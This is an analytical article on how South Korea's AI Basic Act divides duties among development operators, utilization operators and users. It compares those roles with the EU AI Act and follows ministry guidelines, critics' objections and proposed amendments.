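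A studio that makes a film with OpenAI's video generator Sora and sells the film is a user. Ministry officials took the same view of broadcasters and of creators who post AI-made work on YouTube. The studio is not providing AI, because its audience receives only the film and cannot use the generator. It therefore has no duty to label its scenes, even lifelike ones. The officials said that a webtoon artist may also remove the watermark from an AI-made image, provided that the operator had embedded one. But if the studio released an app that let viewers generate their own endings, it would be providing an AI service and would become a utilization operator.

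### The dispute over "by use of"

Whether the studio counts as an operator depends on how the ministry reads one clause. In Park's translation, a utilization operator provides AI products or services "by use of" AI from a development operator. Park writes that this phrase had led people to expect the term to cover businesses that use AI in their work, such as hospitals and banks. The ministry gave more weight to "provides". Its guideline covers firms that provide a product that itself performs an AI function or a service through which users can use AI. It excludes firms that only sell what AI has produced for them.

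Park attributes this reading to worries about the burden across all industries. If working with AI were enough to make a company an AI business operator, a shop that answered customers' emails with a chatbot could have the same kind of legal status as the company that sold it the chatbot.

Park objects that the ministry's reading reverses the ordinary meaning of a "use" operator, which is a business that uses AI. Neither a developer nor a reseller obviously does so. Park also argues that the Assembly more plausibly had in mind businesses that use AI professionally, because the Act follows the EU's law, which puts duties on those businesses. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so a judge could adopt Park's reading.

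The argument from language is good against resellers but weaker against firms like Wrtn, which use another company's model in any ordinary sense and also provide a service. For them, the ministry's reading gives both parts of the clause a meaning. Park's reading also has a difficulty, because a hospital or bank must still provide an "AI service", which the Act defines as a service related to AI products. Whether a diagnosis or a loan qualifies matters at least as much as the meaning of "by use of".

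The drafting history counts against the argument from purpose, because the committee did not adopt Kim Woo-young's separate category for those who operate an AI system for their own work. Article 35 also directs public bodies to give priority to products that have already undergone an impact assessment, which suggests that the supplier does the assessment and the public body is the customer. In favor of the argument, the list of high-impact fields includes decisions by public bodies, which can be operators and which use AI to make decisions far more often than they sell it. The ministry's reading fits the wording better, but not by enough for a hospital or bank to be sure of its legal position.

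Specialists disagree about what the ministry has decided. Eichen counts firms that "use off-the-shelf AI systems to provide services" as utilization operators, and thinks the duty of notice probably applies when an operator uses high-impact AI behind the scenes. By that reading, a bank that uses a screening tool it bought could well be an operator, but Park reads the same guidance as making the bank a user. The courts may not settle the question soon, because the ministry will not impose fines until at least January 2027.

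### Questions from firms, and the bank that builds its own AI

The ministry runs a support desk for firms unsure how to comply. 조 (2026) reported in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* that the desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September 2026. Of these, 212 (46%) concerned transparency and 117 (25%) concerned how to identify high-impact AI. The other 132 covered everything else, so operator status cannot have been the most common topic.

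Some questions about labelling concern which kind of operator should do it. A legal expert quoted by 조 argued that AI model developers should have the duty, because they have the technical means to embed invisible watermarks and utilization operators may not. A bill in committee would divide the duty by role.

According to *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026), Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, asked at a seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026 who should be responsible when a model works properly at delivery but later training or an update makes it faulty. Jeong said the Act does too little to divide responsibility between developers and the companies that run the systems, and suggested keeping records that investigators could use to reconstruct an accident.

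Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, wanted clearer rules to prevent a reading of the Act that Kang called unrealistic. Kang described a financial company that builds its own AI and uses it to screen loan applications. Because the customer receives a loan and the AI never leaves the company, the company could argue that it "provides" no AI and is therefore neither a development operator nor a utilization operator. It might then conclude that it need not tell applicants about the AI, although they can hardly contest an automated assessment they do not know about.

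If the reading Kang fears is correct, nobody has any duties under the Act for a screening tool that a bank builds itself, even though the tool can decide who gets a loan. This is worse than the ordinary case, in which a bank buys the tool and the ministry treats the bank as a user, because in that case the vendor is an operator and has to manage the tool's risks.

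## How do these roles compare with the EU's, and do they put duties on the right party?

Under the EU AI Act, a bank that screens loan applicants with AI has a legal role whether it built the tool or bought it. The Act's main role is the provider, which develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Putting a system into service includes using it oneself, so a bank that builds its own tool is a provider. In both cases the bank is a deployer, meaning a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A distributor makes a system available on the EU market without being its provider or importer.

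The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 used the word "user" for what the final EU Act calls a deployer, and gave that user duties such as following the provider's instructions and monitoring the system. The user in Korea's Act has no duties and is the party that operators have to inform and protect, so a lawyer who learned the term from the 2021 proposal would mistake who has the duties.

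Neither kind of Korean operator matches an EU role. A development operator is usually a provider in EU terms, but so are many utilization operators. For example, a utilization operator that builds a customer chatbot on somebody else's model and markets it under its own name is the chatbot's provider in the EU. A company that resells a finished chatbot is also a utilization operator in Korea, but in the EU it is only a distributor. Under the science ministry's contested reading of "by use of", EU deployers are users in Korea, the same category as people who pay for a chatbot at home.

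The table draws mainly on Park's comparison of the two laws.

| Duty | EU AI Act | AI Basic Act | Ministry's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI is in use | Deployer, at work or for decisions about people; provider, if the AI deals with people directly | Any operator, to users | Utilization operator |
| Labels on AI output | Provider for machine-readable marks; deployer for visible labels | Any operator | Utilization operator |
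| Duties for high-risk or high-impact AI | Mostly the provider; the deployer for oversight during use | Any operator, including a plan to protect users | Both kinds |
| Impact assessment | Some deployers | Any operator, for people's fundamental rights | Utilization operator |
| Safety of the largest systems | Provider of a general-purpose model | Any operator | Development operator |

The EU has postponed its high-risk duties for hiring and credit scoring to December 2027, but its transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (이, 2026).

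### A hiring tool under both laws

In Park's example, company A develops a tool that screens job applicants, B resells it unchanged, company C uses it to recruit, and D applies to C for a job.

In the EU, A is the provider and must design the tool so that people can oversee it. C is the deployer and must assign people to oversee the tool, monitor it in use and tell D, the affected person, about it. A and C therefore both have duties that protect D. B is a distributor with lighter duties, such as checking for the CE marking that shows conformity with EU rules. The EU's impact assessment would probably not apply, because it is mainly for public bodies, firms that provide public services, lenders and some insurers.

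Under the Korean ministry's reading of the Act, A is both a development operator and a utilization operator, B is a utilization operator, and C is a user. A and B must therefore carry out a plan to protect C and tell C that the product it bought runs on AI, which C presumably already knows. The Act does not require anyone to tell D.

D's position might improve if C made applicants talk to an AI interviewer. In *우리 회사는 AI를 '쓰는' 쪽 或 '제공하는' 쪽 (정, 2026)*, a newspaper column, the lawyer Lee Geun-woo explains that a company's role depends on whom the AI reaches, not on whether the company uses it. By that test, C could become a utilization operator because applicants would use the interviewer themselves, and C would then have to notify D. If the same software scored D's written application in the background, C would not have to notify D, although the effect on D could be the same.

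The example also applies only if the tool works alone, because the ministry's guideline covers only fully automated hiring, according to Park. That distinction is hard to apply in practice. At the November seminar that 김 covered, Kang Ji-won said that employees often consult an AI's score before deciding, and somebody then has to work out how much the score influenced the result.

### Duties that the seller may be unable to perform

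The ministry's guidelines expect developers and resellers of high-impact AI to monitor the system while customers use it, respond to problems, collect feedback and carry out regular checks. Park objects that these firms usually have no contact with the people affected and no practical way to intervene. The objection is strongest for B, which may be a small company that only passes on a licence. B also has to try to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights, which Park calls an "imaginary" assessment because B does not yet know which employers will use the tool or for which jobs.

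How far this is true of A depends on how A supplies the tool. If the tool runs on A's servers, A may see every score and can switch the tool off, perhaps more easily than C can. If C runs a copy on its computers, A may see nothing. Assigning each duty to whoever controls the system in use would handle both cases better than the ministry's rule or transferring every duty to C.

The law also eases the burden on resellers. An operator only has to "endeavor" to carry out the impact assessment, and the ministry cannot punish one that does not. B can also rely on measures that A has taken. But Lee warns that B must be able to show that A took them, while the Enforcement Decree only obliges A to try to cooperate. B has to secure the documents by contract, which may be difficult if A is much larger.

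In its December comments on the draft decree, BSA (2025) asked the ministry to delete this reliance rule. It had already asked in October for a clearer division between developers and deployers. One of its objections was that the draft seemed to excuse utilization operators from human oversight and record-keeping, which only a firm that knows the real setting can do. The ministry kept the rule, but the final version, as Lee describes it, leaves oversight and records with the utilization operator. This answers the objection for utilization operators, but not for C, which probably knows the setting best and has no duties.

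The ministry's main defence is that regulating deployers would burden every industry. It also said in January that few uses of AI currently count as high-impact, apart from cars that can drive themselves without a human ready to take over. If so, the misplaced duties do little harm today. The harm would grow as firms automate more decisions, and the ministry says the rules are meant for that future.

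BSA asked the ministry to put the duty to disclose realistic AI-made sound, images and video on whoever publishes them. The maker of an image generator cannot know whether a customer will present a picture as a joke or as news, and may end up labelling everything. This argument is sound for visible labels, though the change would also suit BSA's members, many of which make such tools. It doesn't hold for invisible watermarks, which the maker of the tool is best placed to embed. The EU Act divides the duties accordingly, requiring providers to add machine-readable marks and deployers to add visible labels.

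A bill by Ahn Cheol-soo would divide the work in a similar way, with development operators adding machine-readable marks and utilization operators adding marks that users can recognise. Ahn introduced it on 26 July 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026), and Lee wrote on 16 November that it was still pending. The bill is less like EU law than it looks, because both duties would stay with operators and a film studio that publishes AI-made scenes would still have neither.

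### When somebody changes the system

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a distributor, deployer or other party becomes the provider responsible for a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, though it must usually still supply information and technical help.

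Korea has something like the first half of this, since a firm that changes a system enough becomes a development operator. In Lee's examples, adding instructions and a search of company documents to a general-purpose model would probably not be enough, but retraining the model on a firm's own data to screen loans would be, because the original developer had not planned for that use. These examples partly address BSA's complaint that nobody could tell how much fine-tuning would make a firm a development operator.

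Korea's Act, unlike the EU's, does not expressly release the original developer when another company repurposes its system. If B retrains A's hiring tool to assess borrowers, B becomes a development operator, but A may remain one too. A can reasonably argue that it has no duties for the loan tool, because Article 34 applies to an operator "when providing" high-impact AI, and A never provided a loan tool. A court could accept that argument and reach the same result as EU law. Until one does, A has to decide how much to spend on risks in a product it did not make.

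General-purpose models raise the same question on a larger scale because, as BSA points out, a single language model may be part of hundreds of systems, from translators to coding tools. BSA asked the ministry to apply the safety duties for very large training runs to models, and the high-impact duties only to systems. The statute already supports this limit on the high-impact duties because it defines high-impact AI as a kind of AI system, but the guidelines leave the position of the model's original developer unclear.

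Some of the duties are close to impossible to meet for open-weight models. Under the guidelines, a development operator is expected to give information and training to the utilization operators it supplies, but a developer that publishes its model on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can download models, may not know who those operators are.

### The missing protection for affected persons

Park's most serious objection is that the Act protects the wrong people. The ministry counts deployers as users, so hospitals, employers and railway companies receive protection that Park thinks should go to patients, job applicants and passengers. Park compares AI with pollution, since environmental law protects everyone a dangerous product may harm, not only its buyers. An AI system, Park writes, likewise "does not read contracts to decide whom to affect". A job applicant has no contract with the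 developer and so cannot negotiate protection as a business customer can.

The ministry has tried to cover affected persons through its guidelines. When the AI affects someone other than the user, the guidelines advise operators to design the user-protection plan with those people in mind and to seek their opinions every three or six months. Park argues that the statute gives no basis for this, so an operator could refuse, citing the word "user" in Article 34.

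Still, Park's description of D as "not protected" goes too far. Under the draft guideline that BSA quotes, utilization operators were to try to identify risks to people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights in the actual setting. "People" includes applicants. If B finds that the tool unfairly rejects older candidates and A corrects it, D benefits even though D is not a user. However, D cannot start this process and may never learn that a tool was used. Jeong Jun-hwa told the November seminar that the Act also deals too little with compensation, and that lawmakers should connect it with existing liability law and insurance.

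The civic groups share Park's concern. In September 2025 they called for genuine consultation to protect citizens affected by AI's risks. In a statement on 23 January 2026, the day after the Act took effect, they accused it of turning "a blind eye to citizens' safety and human rights", in Park's translation. The National Human Rights Commission, which Park says largely echoed these groups, recommended in December 2025 that the ministry improve the draft decree to protect human dignity. In September it had also objected to any delay in the regulatory articles. BSA wanted that delay, arguing that a grace period for fines would still leave firms open to investigations and corrective orders.

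Park and the civic groups agree that the law should protect D, but only the civic groups want a European-style law. Park would make deployers tell affected persons about AI, but would leave most other duties at the point of use to the laws of each sector. Impact assessments would at first apply only to public-sector deployers. Under Park's plan, C would have to tell D about the hiring tool, but the Act would not make C supervise it. Whether that is enough depends on how well Korea's employment law handles automated hiring, which Park's article does not examine.

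### Repairs since enactment

In April 2025 the lawmaker Hwang Jeong-a proposed postponing the Act by three years, but the Science and ICT Committee did not support the bill. The presidential council then took up amendments to the Act in its AI Action Plan, which it first drafted in December 2025 and finalised on 25 February 2026.

Item 34 of the plan says that the regulatory articles and draft rules "lack clarity, equity, enforceability, and international consistency". It calls amendment after the Act takes effect a second-best approach. The council asked the ministry to make these changes to the Act:

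- replace "user" with "affected person" as the party the Act protects
- divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and deployers
- settle how far a developer is responsible for what others do with its AI
- improve the transparency rules

The council also asked the ministry to change the decree and guidelines to exclude general-purpose models from high-impact AI, specify who is responsible after a major modification, and adjust the duties for open-weight models when somebody can identify the deployer. It also asked the ministry to ease the duties at the point of use that utilization operators now carry. Making only this last change could leave a gap. Relieving B makes sense if C takes over those duties, but C can do so only once the Assembly amends the Act or the ministry changes its reading.

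Item 34 closely matches Park's criticisms because Park chaired the drafting of its prototype, a proposal at the Korean Association for AI and Law. Park also belongs to the council's Global Cooperation Division. The council's adoption of these points shows that they have official support, but it does not independently confirm that Park is right.

The ministry set up a 50-person research group in late March 2026, with separate panels for academics, industry and civil society. A smaller group began turning the research group's ideas into legal text in September, 이나연 (2026) reported in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*. Where the panels disagree sharply, the drafters may write two or more versions of an article. The ministry planned to pursue the changes in the last quarter of the year.

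Lawmakers have moved faster but proposed smaller changes. The amendments in force since 21 July concern promotion, such as the use of AI by public bodies. Lawmakers introduced nine more bills between 22 June and 3 August, and none of those that 안 describes redefines "operator" or "user". Some would change who has duties or who gets protection. Chae Hyun-il's bill would require public bodies, as deployers, to review security before they use AI. Jeon Jong-deok's would extend high-impact AI beyond hiring to assigning and managing workers. A separate law already requires public-sector deployers, such as welfare offices, to assess the impact of their AI from 28 February 2027, a duty that private employers will not have.

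Kang worried that AI for purely internal use might escape regulation, but business groups want less regulation of it. In October the Federation of Korean Industries proposed 19 changes to the Act and complained that such AI faces the same regulation as services for customers, according to 박 (2026), in *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의*.

On 6 November the presidential council decided that ministries should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones. 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, reports that lawmakers had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months. The decision favours repairing the Act, but under it, rules for firms should clarify existing standards rather than add duties. The council may see moving a duty from B to C as clarification, but it would be a new duty for C, and every employer, hospital and bank in C's position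 has a reason to say so.

The media regulator is nevertheless planning a separate law to protect users of AI services. Under an outline presented on 30 November, the law would limit chatbot designs that encourage emotional dependence and would let users stop an AI agent, a program that acts on their behalf, at any time. *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽⋯챗봇 과몰입 막고 에이전트 통제권 보장* (서, 2026) reports that the new law would take priority over the AI Basic Act on user protection, with adjustments for overlapping duties. Han Seung-hye of the Korea Internet Corporations Association objected that service companies could become liable for technical features that only the model's developer can change.
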